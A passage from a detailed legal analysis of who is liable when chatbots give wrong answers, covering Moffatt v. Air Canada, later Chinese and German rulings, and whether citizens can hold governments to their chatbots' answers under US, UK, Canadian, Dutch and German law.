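Moffatt also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the agent mentioned whether customers could claim it afterwards. Moffatt then booked the outward flight for $794.98 and, five days later, the flight home for $845.38.

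Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before flying home, and was still emailing the airline in February 2023. An Air Canada representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out that its reply had linked to the correct page, and the airline did not pay.

### How Moffatt proved the claim

Moffatt did not name a legal ground for the claim. Rivers treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements under a 1993 ruling of the Supreme Court of Canada. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Moffatt had to prove that each element was more likely than not.

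Rivers briefly found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer. The airline therefore had to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. The inaccuracy was also easy to establish, since the chatbot's answer conflicted with Air Canada's own policy and the airline's representative had conceded the point.

Negligence is normally harder to prove, because a company can take reasonable care and still make a mistake. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but the airline supplied no evidence of how it had built or tested the chatbot. Barry Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, regrets that the ruling explains so little about why the airline was negligent. He suggests that Air Canada might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. An operator with good test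 records could therefore win an otherwise similar case.

Rivers accepted that Moffatt had relied on the chatbot and found this reasonable, since a customer cannot know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He also accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price. Moffatt had looked into the discount before booking and applied for it within the period the chatbot gave, which supported this.

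### The arguments the airline lost

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It gave no reasons for this position. Taken literally, the argument would also free companies from responsibility for what their staff tell customers. Rivers said the argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate entity, and he called it "a remarkable submission". National Magazine's *Proving AI's misrepresentations* mistakenly attributed the "separate entity" description to the airline. Rivers reasoned that a chatbot is part of the company's website and that the company is "responsible for all the information on its website", whether a fixed page or a chatbot provides it.

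This is the best-supported part of the ruling, because courts had long treated computers as tools of the businesses that use them. Sookman cites a 1972 US case in which an appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued. The reasoning also applies easily to government, since a tax agency's chatbot is part of its website just as an airline's is.

Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the "Bereavement travel" page, which the chatbot's reply had linked to. Rivers rejected this argument because the airline had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of its website against another.

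That should worry agencies that rely on source links to make up for wrong answers. But official chatbots often tell users to check the answers they give, and there was no evidence that Air Canada's did. A person who ignores a clear instruction to check has a weaker claim to have reasonably relied on the answer, even if most people would have ignored the instruction too.

The airline's remaining defence was based on its tariff, the terms on which it carries passengers. The airline described those terms but did not submit them, and Rivers held that it had not proved a contractual defence.

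### How the tribunal reached $812.02

Moffatt claimed $880, the difference between the price of the two tickets and two bereavement fares of $380 each. Air Canada was best placed to know the bereavement fare but gave no other figure, so Rivers accepted $380. He reduced the claim because Moffatt had left out the taxes and fixed charges also payable on the cheaper tickets.

| Flight | Fare | Fixed charges | Tax | Total in the ruling |
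|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver to Toronto, as paid | $695.00 | $62.12 | $37.86 | $794.98 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, as paid | $681.00 | $67.12 | $97.26 | $845.38 |
| Vancouver to Toronto, reduced fare | $380.00 | $62.12 | $22.11 | $474.23 |
| Toronto to Vancouver, reduced fare | $380.00 | $67.12 | $58.13 | $505.25 |

Rivers found that Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 but owed only $979.48, and awarded the difference of $650.88 as damages. Interest of $36.14 and tribunal fees of $125 brought the total to $812.02. Rivers refused to deduct a $200 coupon that the airline had offered, because Moffatt said they had not accepted it.

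The ruling contains two errors of $10 each. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 in total, and the reduced fare from Vancouver to Toronto was $464.23 including charges and tax. The correct difference is $670.88, so Moffatt received $20 too little.

Rivers aimed to put Moffatt in the position they would have been in if the chatbot had not misled them. He measured the loss as the price paid minus the market value of the flights, which he took to be the bereavement fare. This is questionable, because Moffatt presumably paid the market price for a last-minute ticket. The amount is easier to justify on the basis that Moffatt could have asked for the discount before flying if they had been given correct information.

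The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a loss rather than enforcing the chatbot's promise, although in effect Air Canada had to honour that promise, apart from the $20. The two approaches can lead to different outcomes. If the airline had offered no bereavement fares and the chatbot had invented them, correct information would not have got Moffatt a cheaper ticket, so the false answer would arguably not have caused a loss. Citizens who want to hold a government to what it told them usually rely on estoppel or legitimate expectation instead.

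### How far the ruling reaches

The order is binding on Air Canada, and Moffatt could have enforced it through the provincial court, but no court has to follow the tribunal's reasoning. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that *Moffatt* "is not a court decision". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email discussion among private-law scholars, Daly (2024) pointed out that parties generally cannot use lawyers before this tribunal, which may explain why the airline's arguments were so thin. A public body with experienced lawyers would probably produce its terms of use, test results and evidence of its warnings.

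The tribunal based the duty of care on Air Canada's commercial relationship with its customer. Someone asking a tax agency about a deadline has no such relationship with the agency, so a court would need another basis for the duty. Negligence claims against public authorities also face other obstacles. Rivers had no reason to consider whether a public agency owes a similar duty, so the ruling leaves that possibility open.

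According to Sookman, Air Canada also does not appear to have relied on any website terms that limited its liability. He told National Magazine that if customers know they are dealing with an AI, that could affect whether it is reasonable for them to rely on its answer. Agencies that display prominent warnings would make that argument.

The tribunal also did not find out what kind of software the chatbot was. An Air Canada spokesperson told National Magazine that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available. If so, a person probably wrote the sentence about 90 days, which is fairly easy to call careless because the company's policy was the opposite. With a retrieval-augmented chatbot, no employee writes the false sentence, so a claimant would have to show carelessness in the choice of sources, the testing or the failure to correct known errors.

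When a chatbot uses generative software, the company that supplied the software is another possible defendant. Lawyers interviewed by National Magazine said that Canadian courts had not decided whether an AI developer owes a duty of care to a customer it has no contract with. If a chatbot that a government agency bought from a supplier misleads a citizen, the agency and the supplier could blame each other.

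### Rulings since *Moffatt*

The later ruling most like *Moffatt* on its facts favoured the chatbot's developer. In June 2025 a Chinese user named Liang asked a general-purpose AI app about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, its reply repeated the claim and promised him 100,000 yuan (about US$14,400) if it was wrong. After he showed it the university's own information, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in December 2025. Press reports of the ruling, including Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, appeared in January 2026.

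The court did not hold the developer to the promise. According to Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI hallucination"), the court reasoned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot make a binding declaration, either for itself or for the company. It also reasoned that the company had not used the app to convey such an offer or indicated that it would be bound by the app's output, and that ordinary social expectations gave Liang no good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

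Liang's claim for being misled also failed. The court rejected the stricter rules that apply to defective products and required proof of fault. It expected a provider to screen out illegal content, warn users conspicuously that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual methods to improve accuracy. The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval-augmented generation, so the court found no fault. Liang had also not proved that he suffered any loss or that the false answer affected his application.

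The difference in evidence helps explain why the two rulings had different results. Moffatt proved a loss, and Air Canada offered no evidence that it had taken care or given any warning. In the Hangzhou case, the developer had evidence of both, and Liang did not prove a loss. If other courts adopt the Hangzhou court's approach, an agency whose chatbot has visible warnings and a standard retrieval system would have a good defence.

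But part of the court's reasoning does not apply well to an official chatbot. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), an account by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, explains that the court thought it unrealistic to check every answer from an app that takes unpredictable questions on any subject. A benefits agency knows which subjects its users will ask about and employs people who know the rules. A judge of the Hangzhou court also commented that the public should not treat generative AI as a reliable authority, which is harder for a government to say about a tool it offers as a source of official information.

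A German court took a stricter view in May 2026, in a case described in DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). A consumer association had sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment company run by two doctors known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The company's chatbot had falsely told users that the two were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and had drawn only on the company's own texts, which did not contain the false claim.

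The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the company responsible because the company had enough control over the chatbot, which it showed by quickly blocking the false answers after the association complained. The court also reasoned that many people trust a computer's answer because they think machines make fewer errors than humans, so it rejected the argument that consumers know AI makes mistakes and check what it tells them.

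The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the false claims and to pay €260 towards the association's costs. It did not hold the company to those claims or award damages, since no patient had alleged a loss. According to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final as of June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. The judgment rests on a law against misleading commercial practices, which would not obviously cover a public body explaining tax rules.

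DLA Piper sees a possible trend in the Hamm and Air Canada rulings towards holding companies strictly liable (without proof of fault) for what their chatbots say. Two decisions are little evidence of a trend, and the Hangzhou ruling points the other way. Rivers also at least formally applied a negligence test.

In three other cases, claimants sued over false statements an AI had made about them, not over false answers they had acted on. In LG München I (2026), a Munich court held Google directly liable for false claims about companies in its AI search summaries and granted an interim injunction. *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves", which is similar to Air Canada's argument about the "Bereavement travel" page. A Hamburg court held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable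 for falsely stating that an association received government money, according to OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026). In the US state of Georgia, a judge found OpenAI not liable for a false ChatGPT statement about a radio host, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*.

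As of June 2026, DLA Piper knew of no decided US case like *Moffatt*. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that the claimant was partly at fault. *Moffatt* remains a standard reference even abroad. In October 2026, *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability* (Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, 2026) used it as the starting point for considering the position of South African companies.

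As of late 2026, searches in English, German, Dutch and Chinese had found no ruling against a public body over a chatbot's false statement. The searches were not exhaustive and would miss cases that agencies settled privately. Perhaps few misled citizens can prove a loss and also have a copy of the answer. Moffatt gave the tribunal a screenshot of the chatbot's exact words, but a user who had closed the window might have been unable to prove what the chatbot said.

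## Can a citizen hold the state to what its chatbot said?

A citizen who tries to hold the state to a chatbot's answer wants the authority to apply the rule as the chatbot stated it, even though the law is different. That is more than Moffatt won from Air Canada, which was compensation for a loss. No court appears to have ruled on such a claim, so the best guide is older cases about letters, leaflets, phone calls and conversations with officials. Citizens usually lose those cases in the United States and Canada. In Britain they sometimes win, and Dutch and German law protects them better in some situations.

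### Why courts resist

Suppose a benefit is open to people who earn up to $30,000 a year, but the agency's chatbot gives the limit as $35,000. If that answer bound the agency, whoever wrote the wrong figure would in effect have amended the law for the people who saw it. Anyone earning between the two figures who had asked the chatbot could claim money that the legislature never granted, while a neighbour with the same income who had read the statute would get nothing.

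The opposing argument is that it would be unfair to let the state disown its chatbot's answers. The state writes the rules, employs the people who understand them and invites the public to ask, yet a person who asked in good faith would bear all the harm from the state's mistake.

A chatbot can repeat the same wrong figure to thousands of people, while a clerk's mistake affects only the people that clerk serves. Honouring the chatbot's figure would therefore cost the public far more than honouring a clerk's, but refusing to honour it would also hurt far more people.

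### The United States

The leading American case concerned a family of Idaho wheat farmers, the Merrills. In 1945 they applied to insure 460 acres of spring wheat with the Federal Crop Insurance Corporation, a government body. They told its local agents that they were reseeding 400 of those acres, which had already been planted with winter wheat, and the agents said the whole crop was insurable. But a regulation in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, excluded reseeded wheat. Drought then destroyed most of the crop, and the Corporation refused to pay for the reseeded acres.

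In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), the Supreme Court upheld the corporation's refusal to pay by five votes to four, holding that anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that its agent has exceeded his authority. Justice Jackson, dissenting, thought it absurd to assume that every farmer who insures his crops knows what is in the Federal Register. His objection applies equally to people who ask a chatbot because they cannot find or follow the regulations.

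In *Heckler v. Community Health Services* (1984), the Supreme Court sided with the government but declined to rule that estoppel could never work against the government. A non-profit that provided home health care in Pennsylvania had asked the insurer administering its Medicare payments how to treat some federal job-training grants. The insurer's manager repeatedly gave it the wrong answer, always orally, and the government later demanded about $71,000 back. The Court reasoned that the non-profit had lost only money it should never have had, and that it should not have relied on oral advice.

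The Court also explained that written advice deserves more trust because its author has to think about it and other people can review it. The pre-written answers of the IRS's Interactive Tax Assistant fit that description. A government lawyer could argue that a retrieval-augmented chatbot's answer is closer to an offhand remark at a counter, because no official has reviewed it.

Claims for benefits face a further obstacle. Charles Richmond, a retired Navy welder, had a disability pension that would stop if he earned too much. He asked a Navy personnel office how much he could earn, and it gave him a rule that Congress had already changed. Richmond worked extra hours as a school bus driver, exceeded the new limit and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993. In *OPM v. Richmond* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution allows payments from the Treasury only if Congress has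 authorised them, so wrong advice cannot entitle anyone to a benefit that a statute denies. The Court also noted that it had reversed every finding of estoppel against the government that it had reviewed.

A chatbot could easily repeat the Navy's mistake by retrieving a page with an old income limit. After *Richmond*, a user who lost a federal benefit that way could not get it back through estoppel. The ruling does not settle disputes that don't involve claims for Treasury money, such as those over permits or immigration status. But lower federal courts that still allow estoppel in such cases usually require "affirmative misconduct", meaning something worse than carelessness. An accidental chatbot error would be unlikely to qualify.

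In *Matto v. Commissioner*, decided on 21 July 2026, the US Tax Court similarly held that wrong oral advice does not bind the IRS (Current Federal Tax Developments, *Limitations of Interest Abatement Claims Under I.R.C. § 6404(e)(1)*, 2026). David and Krista Matto amended their 2020 tax return after their two dental companies received a payroll tax credit. They paid the extra $37,546 in tax, and the IRS then charged them $5,438 in interest. The court accepted their claim that an IRS agent had told them by phone that they would owe no interest for that year.

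The Mattos also asked the IRS to cancel the interest under a law that covers unreasonable errors and delays by its staff. Berry (2026), in *Tax Court Ruling*, reports that they failed to prove any such error or delay. The law applies only to "ministerial or managerial" acts, and the regulations exclude decisions about how tax law applies. A taxpayer may therefore have grounds for relief if an employee loses a file, but not if the employee misstates the law, which is the kind of mistake at issue with chatbots.

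City governments are hard to bind too. In *Parkview Associates v. City of New York* (1988), the state's highest court let the city revoke part of a building permit issued by mistake. The developer eventually had to remove the top twelve floors of a Manhattan tower. If a formal permit did not bind the city, an answer from its MyCity chatbot was even less likely to. Binding the city to the chatbot's answer on housing vouchers would also have harmed tenants, because it denied a right that tenants have.

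### Britain

British courts recognise estoppel against public bodies, but it rarely helps a taxpayer whom an official has misinformed about the law. The Upper Tribunal's *MWL International Ltd & Anor v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026) shows why. In 1993 a tax inspector agreed with a businessman, David Walpole, that his companies' cars were "pooled cars", which were exempt from national insurance contributions. One condition of the agreement was that every employee who used the cars also owned another car. The statute instead required any private use to be merely incidental. HMRC later demanded contributions for 2015 to 2020.

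The tribunal held that the agreement did not prevent HMRC from applying the statute. HMRC could not have signed a contract to ignore the statute, so estoppel could not make it do so either. The companies had relied on the agreement for decades, but that did not change the result.

Legitimate expectation gives citizens a better chance. The doctrine allows a court to hold an authority to a clear assurance if going back on it would be an abuse of power. In England, that can mean ordering the authority to deliver the outcome it promised. The usual test for tax advice comes from *R v Inland Revenue Commissioners, ex parte MFK Underwriting Agents* (1990), in which investors had asked officials how the returns on certain bonds would be taxed. To hold the tax authority to its answer, a taxpayer must have:

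- disclosed all the relevant facts;
- made clear that they wanted a fully considered answer, and what they would use it for;
- received an answer that was clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualification.

The investors lost. Lord Justice Bingham said that a taxpayer can normally expect only to be "taxed according to statute, not concession or a wrong view of the law".

A court will hold HMRC to even a clear assurance given by mistake only if going back on it would be conspicuously unfair, because HMRC has a duty to collect the tax that is due. In a 1996 case, Unilever succeeded because tax officials had accepted its late claims for about 20 years and then rejected new ones without warning. The Upper Tribunal said Walpole's companies would have failed this test, partly because they had already saved tax under the agreement for more than ten years.

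HMRC has turned these principles into instructions for its staff. Under *ADML1300*, a page of HMRC's internal manual on administrative law, incorrect advice binds HMRC only if the customer asked for fully considered advice, gave all the relevant information and got a clear answer without qualification. The customer must also have acted on the advice and be worse off if HMRC applies the correct law. Courts are slightly more flexible on these last two conditions. In a ruling quoted by Tax Adviser, a professional magazine, the court treated them as relevant but not essential.

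It is unclear whether these instructions cover chatbots. According to HMRC's *ADML1100*, the instructions apply to advice about a customer's own case, given in writing, in person or by phone. They do not apply to misleading published guidance, which staff must refer to a technical team. A chatbot's answer replies to one person's question, as advice does, but it is built from published guidance, and no member of staff has looked at the person's case.

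Two recent rulings help taxpayers, though each has limits. In the High Court's *R (on the application of Hotelbeds UK Ltd) v HMRC* (2025), a hotel-room wholesaler tried to reclaim about £10.2 million in value added tax (VAT) for which it had no invoices. HMRC had paid two earlier claims on similar evidence but refused these later ones. The court held that a public body must follow its published policy unless it has a good reason not to, and that the policy means what a reasonable reader would take it to mean at face value. It found that HMRC had misapplied its policy, that the refusal was irrational and that paying was the only lawful decision.

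*Landmark VAT Ruling Should Shift HMRC Reply On Guidance* (2025), by the law firm Kennedys, welcomes the end of HMRC's stock response that guidance is not law and so HMRC need not follow it. The ruling is welcome, but it helps a misinformed taxpayer less than this suggests. VAT law gave HMRC discretion to accept other evidence instead of an invoice, so paying Hotelbeds did not break any statute. The judge also found that none of the three guidance documents was written for a business with no invoice at all, and she did not decide whether Hotelbeds had a legitimate expectation.

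*Hotelbeds* suggests that a chatbot user should look for the official page behind the answer. If the page is favourable, the user can rely on it directly because it is published policy. If the page contradicts the chatbot, *Hotelbeds* favours HMRC. GOV.UK Chat may also miss the most useful guidance because, according to LITRG, it does not draw on HMRC's manuals, and one of the documents Hotelbeds relied on came from such a manual.

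The second ruling concerns a direct message from HMRC to Treasures of Brazil, a jewellery business that had applied to register for VAT from 1 October 2022. HMRC told the business to wait until its registration was confirmed before charging customers VAT. Confirmation came at the end of December, and HMRC demanded VAT for the three months from 1 October. HMRC's website did explain that businesses may need to account for VAT while they wait and can raise their prices to cover it.

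In October 2024 the First-tier Tribunal cancelled the demand. According to the tax manager Andrea Manzini, the tribunal reasoned that a specific statement to a taxpayer must be expected to override more general guidance. That reasoning would help someone whose chatbot answer contradicted an official page. But the message in this case came from HMRC itself and concerned the company's own registration. The tribunal's decisions also do not bind other tribunals.

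### Canada

Canadian courts also recognise legitimate expectation, but only as a source of procedural rights. A court can make an agency keep a promise to consult someone before making a decision, but it will not use the doctrine to order a particular result that the agency promised.

The Federal Court of Appeal applied this limit in *Siam v. Canada*, 2026 FCA 91. Mohamed Siam wanted to challenge an 18 August 2023 reassessment of his 2016 taxes. The courts found that it was a kind of late reassessment, made at a taxpayer's request, to which the Income Tax Act allows no objection. But the CRA had told Siam that he could object, both in the notice of reassessment and through the officer handling his case. The Tax Court threw out his appeal in May 2025.

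The appeal court accepted that the information was wrong but still ruled against the taxpayer, with costs. According to Carolino's (2026) *Federal appeal court upholds quashed appeal of reassessment despite CRA’s wrong advice*, the court held that an official's mistake could not create a right of appeal that the statute prohibits. It suggested only that the CRA could review its practices.

Because Parliament had taken away the right of appeal, the court treated it as substantive, although it would sound procedural to most people. So a chatbot's promise of a hearing might bind a Canadian agency if the law left the agency free to hold one, but a chatbot could not extend a statutory appeal deadline by misstating it. Siam's case was also stronger than most chatbot claims would be, since he had an official notice addressed to him and an officer who confirmed it.

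Canadian taxpayers can use other arguments. Fasken's *Milgram Foundation CRA reversal on voluntary disclosure decision* (2024) describes a foundation's challenge to the CRA's decision to reopen tax years as far back as 1998. The foundation argued that the decision was unreasonable, an abuse of process and a breach of its legitimate expectations, and the Federal Court sided with it. But that dispute was about how the agency had handled one taxpayer's disclosure, not about a wrong explanation of the law.

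### The Netherlands and Germany

Dutch courts assess an official's statement from the citizen's point of view. In a 2019 ruling about a roof terrace in Amsterdam, the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, set out three steps. A court first asks whether officials gave a reasonable person the impression that the authority had taken a deliberate position on their case. It then asks whether that person could reasonably assume the officials spoke for the body with the power to decide. Finally, it weighs the citizen's expectation against other interests, including those of third parties such as neighbours.

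The second step is almost the opposite of *Merrill*, where the farmers bore the risk that the agents had exceeded their authority. The first step is harder for a chatbot user to meet, because a general explanation of the rules is rarely a deliberate position on one person's case.

Dutch tax law partly fills that gap. The Dutch Supreme Court has long allowed taxpayers to rely even on wrong general information from the tax authority, such as a brochure, if they meet three strict conditions. The taxpayer must have had no reason to notice the error, must have acted or failed to act because of it, and must have suffered harm beyond owing the tax legally due. A woman who paid for a course because an official website wrongly called it deductible could meet all three. A man who asked about a payment he had already received could not meet the second, because the wrong answer did not change anything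 he did.

German law is stricter about form. Under section 38 of the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a promise to make or not make a particular decision is valid only if the competent authority gives it in writing. A valid promise can bind the authority even if it rests on a legal mistake, although the authority can sometimes withdraw it. A chatbot's explanation would almost certainly not qualify, because it does not promise a decision and no competent official has issued it.

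Germany's social security law is more generous. If someone misses out on a benefit because an agency gave them wrong information, the courts can require the agency to put them in the position they would have been in with the right information. The person does not have to prove that anyone was at fault. For example, if an agency wrongly tells a mother that she can wait until next year to apply for a benefit, it may have to treat her late application as if she had made it on time.

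But the agency can only do what the law allows. It cannot pay a benefit to someone who never qualified, so a mother earning $33,000 in the earlier example would still get nothing. Charles Richmond would probably have lost too, because no official could undo the overtime he had worked.

This rule seems well suited to chatbot errors. It helps people who lost a real entitlement because they were misinformed about a deadline or a form, and it avoids the main objection to binding the state because it never grants anything the legislature has refused. It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer would trigger the rule, since no Dutch or German court appears to have applied any of these rules to a chatbot.

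### The English test and a wrong answer from GOV.UK Chat

No British court has ruled on an answer from GOV.UK Chat, so what follows is analysis and not settled law. In LITRG's test, the chatbot wrongly answered that giving a house to a sister triggers no capital gains tax. Suppose a woman gets that answer and, because of it, gives her sister a second home that has gained £100,000 in value. If she pays the higher rate of 24% and has no other gains, she would owe about £23,000.

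**Whose statement was it?** The woman wants to hold HMRC to an answer from GOV.UK Chat, but the Government Digital Service, part of another department, runs that chatbot. In *R (Bloggs 61) v Home Secretary* (2003), the Court of Appeal held that assurances from the police to a prisoner did not bind the Prison Service, because the police had no authority to give them on its behalf. HMRC could likewise argue that the Government Digital Service had no authority to give assurances on its behalf. She could reply that the government presents GOV.UK as a single official source and that HMRC supplies the site's tax guidance. This problem would not arise with HMRC's own digital assistant.

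Her claim is probably weakest on whether she disclosed the facts and asked for considered advice. Her one-line question did not mention that the house was a second home, when she bought it, what it had cost, or that she was about to give it away. The chatbot's answer could have been right if the house had always been her main home, because a tax relief usually covers that. Nor can anyone seriously expect a fully considered ruling from a chatbot within seconds.

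She could object that she did not know which facts mattered and that the chatbot did not ask. HMRC's *BIM00520*, another page of staff guidance, warns that a customer may leave out an important fact without realising it is relevant, and tells staff to find out as much as possible before advising. Her objection is a good criticism of the chatbot's design, but under the *MFK* test the taxpayer must still supply the facts.

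**Was the answer clear and unqualified?** The answer was clear, but the material around it qualified it. Under the *GOV.UK app terms and conditions*, which also cover the chatbot, the government does not guarantee that information is accurate, complete or suitable for a user's individual requirements. The terms also state, "We do not publish advice on the GOV.UK app." According to the consumer organisation Which?, every answer encourages the user to check it.

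A disclaimer in the terms does not automatically defeat a legitimate expectation. In public law, it matters mainly as evidence of what a reasonable user would have understood. A very similar notice in GOV.UK's *Terms and conditions* covers the site's ordinary pages, yet *Hotelbeds* shows that a court can still require HMRC to follow its published guidance. If the notice were enough to defeat an expectation, HMRC could have relied on it to depart from any of that guidance.

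The warning that AI can make mistakes is more damaging, because it concerns the reliability of the answer she received. The Supreme Court gave weight to a similar caution in *Gaines-Cooper* (2011), where three taxpayers had relied on an official booklet about tax residence. Its preface said that whether the guidance was appropriate in a particular case would depend on all the facts. Most of the judges rejected the taxpayers' argument, as *Tax Authority Advice and the Public* recounts.

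The woman could point to the government's promise of "instant, clear and reliable answers" when it launched the chatbot, reported in *Government’s AI chatbot now available for tax queries* (2026), an article from ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. A court might think it unfair for the government to advertise reliability and then rely on the small print. But the warnings also appear in the app, where she would have seen them more recently than a press release.

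**Does the source link matter?** If the answer linked to a page stating that gifts count as sales at market value, HMRC would argue that she could have found the correct rule by following the link. A similar argument failed in *Moffatt*, but GOV.UK Chat tells its users to check its answers. She could cite *Treasures of Brazil* to argue that the specific reply overrides the general page. The link would hurt her case less if the page was unclear about gifts to relatives, and it would help her case if the page contained the same mistake.

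**Did she rely on the answer, and would making her pay be unfair enough?** This is the strongest part of her claim. She asked before the gift, and she could say she would have kept the house if she had known about the tax. She may be unable to get it back, and she has no sale proceeds to pay the tax with. Unlike Walpole's companies, she has not had years of tax savings from the mistake. But she would have to show a high degree of unfairness, because the statute requires HMRC to collect the tax and other people who give away second homes have to pay it.

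She would probably lose, because the missing facts and the repeated instruction to check the answer would each make it hard to show that she was given a clear assurance she was entitled to rely on. Which? also thinks the warnings and links make a successful challenge unlikely. The pensioner who asked about the winter fuel payment would have an even weaker claim, because the reply itself suggested checking the income threshold.

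Her claim would be stronger if she had described the house, its history and the planned gift in full, and had received an unqualified answer that repeated those details. It would be stronger still if the law left HMRC some discretion, as it did in *Hotelbeds*, because a court could then hold HMRC to the answer without making it break a statute.

She would also have to prove what the chatbot told her. Which? reports that the app keeps a user's conversations for 90 days and the government keeps its logs for 12 months. HMRC usually has four years after the end of a tax year to issue an assessment, so both records could be gone before she learned of the problem. LITRG advises users to take screenshots.

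Tax tribunals can consider legitimate expectation only in some kinds of appeal, depending on the wording of the statute. In *MWL* the Upper Tribunal called for new legislation or a higher court ruling to clear up the uncertainty. If the tribunal can't consider her argument, she would need judicial review in the High Court, which she must normally start within three months and which could easily cost more than the £23,000 at stake.

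A taxpayer who needs an answer that HMRC will stand by can apply for a clearance, a written reply about a particular transaction. According to HMRC's *Find out about the Non-Statutory Clearance Service* (2026), applicants must first have read the relevant guidance in full or contacted the helpline. McLaughlin points out in *Will HMRC stick to its word* that HMRC may no longer be bound by a clearance if the courts change their reading of the law.

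## Can a misled citizen get compensation or escape a penalty?

If no court will hold an agency to its chatbot's answer, the law applies as written. A person misled by the chatbot may still be able to win damages, recover a lost entitlement, have a penalty cancelled, or get a payment that the government isn't legally required to make.

An invented case helps to compare these routes. A widow qualifies for a benefit worth 500 a month in local currency. Payments run from the day her husband died if she applies within three months of his death, and otherwise only from the day she applies. In the first week she tells the agency's chatbot when he died and asks how long she has to apply, and it answers twelve months. She applies after ten months and so loses 5,000 in benefit. She has also paid 300 in interest on money she borrowed to get by.

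### Suing for negligence in England and Canada

Damages could cover both the benefit and the interest, but the widow would first have to show that the agency owed her a duty of care. English courts are reluctant to find one. *Duty of Care* (Goudie, 2021) summarises the principles from a High Court ruling of that year. A public authority does not owe a duty merely by exercising its statutory powers, including when it gives advice as part of its work. It can owe one where a private party would, for instance because it has assumed responsibility towards the person.

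Benefits agencies are especially well protected against negligence claims. In *Rowley* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that the Child Support Agency owed parents and children no duty of care in assessing, collecting or enforcing maintenance, according to Landmark Chambers' *Court of Appeal decides that the Child Support Agency does not owe*.

The High Court's *Murdoch v Department for Work and Pensions* (2010) shows how much a claimant can lose. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) stopped Robert Murdoch's benefits in April 2002 because he had missed a medical examination. The DWP reversed its decision in July after he proved that its letters had gone to the wrong address, but it did not pay the £7,265.61 in arrears until the following March. Murdoch said that he had meanwhile borrowed £7,260 from an unregulated lender and eventually had to repay £67,000. The county court rejected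 his negligence claim. On appeal, the High Court followed *Rowley* and held that a duty of care could arise only if consistent with the statutory benefits scheme, according to CASCAIDr's *Robert Murdoch v Department for Work & Pensions [2010] EWHC 1988* (2017).

Claimants have done better when an official stepped outside routine work. The Independent's *Law Report* (1996) recounts that in *Welton*, an environmental health officer threatened to close a guest house unless its owners carried out building work that turned out to be unnecessary. The Court of Appeal (1996) upheld damages of £39,522 against the council. In *Lambert v West Devon Borough Council* (1997), a council was liable for a building control officer's planning advice. According to Estates Gazette, the officer had told a homeowner by phone that he could start building, although the council had no power to decide planning applications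 there.

Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Neil Martin Ltd v R & C Commrs [2007] EWCA Civ 1041* (2007) describes a case in which the Court of Appeal drew a similar line for tax officials. A tax employee had filled in an application for a builder without the builder's authority, which delayed his paperwork and cost him money. The court held that the employee owed the builder a duty of care. Truman (2007) points out in *What's the form?* that employees doing their ordinary work owe no such duty.

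The widow would rely on *Lambert*, since she too asked about her own situation and got a clear wrong answer. But she would probably still lose. Answering questions about benefits is the agency's ordinary work, and *Rowley* and *Murdoch* both concerned benefits or similar schemes. She would also have to prove that someone had been careless in building, testing or correcting the chatbot.

A disclaimer would not necessarily decide the case. In 1978 a couple bought a house for £9,000 after a council valuer had inspected it for a mortgage. The council's form disclaimed responsibility for the property's condition, and three years later the couple found the house was unsaleable. Estates Gazette reports that the trial judge held that the disclaimer did not protect the council. The House of Lords agreed in 1989, because a statute on unfair terms allowed such a notice only if it was reasonable.

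The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now applies a fairness test to notices aimed at consumers, and its definition of a business includes the activities of government departments. So a notice that simply denies liability might fail. A warning that answers may be wrong would still make it harder for the widow to show that it was reasonable to rely on the chatbot. Her case also differs from the couple's because they had paid for their inspection, while official chatbots are free.

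Canadian law is less settled. The widow would have to prove the same five elements of negligent misrepresentation as Moffatt did, but the duty of care in that case rested on a commercial relationship, which she lacks. In *R. v. Imperial Tobacco* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada held that the government owed smokers no duty of care for its statements about low-tar cigarettes, partly because it had addressed the public at large and had no specific dealings with them. A chatbot user can at least point to a specific exchange. Lower courts have disagreed about whether tax officials owe taxpayers a duty of care. A British Columbia judge found that auditors did in *Leroux* (2014), but Alberta's appeal court rejected such a duty in *Grenon* (2017).

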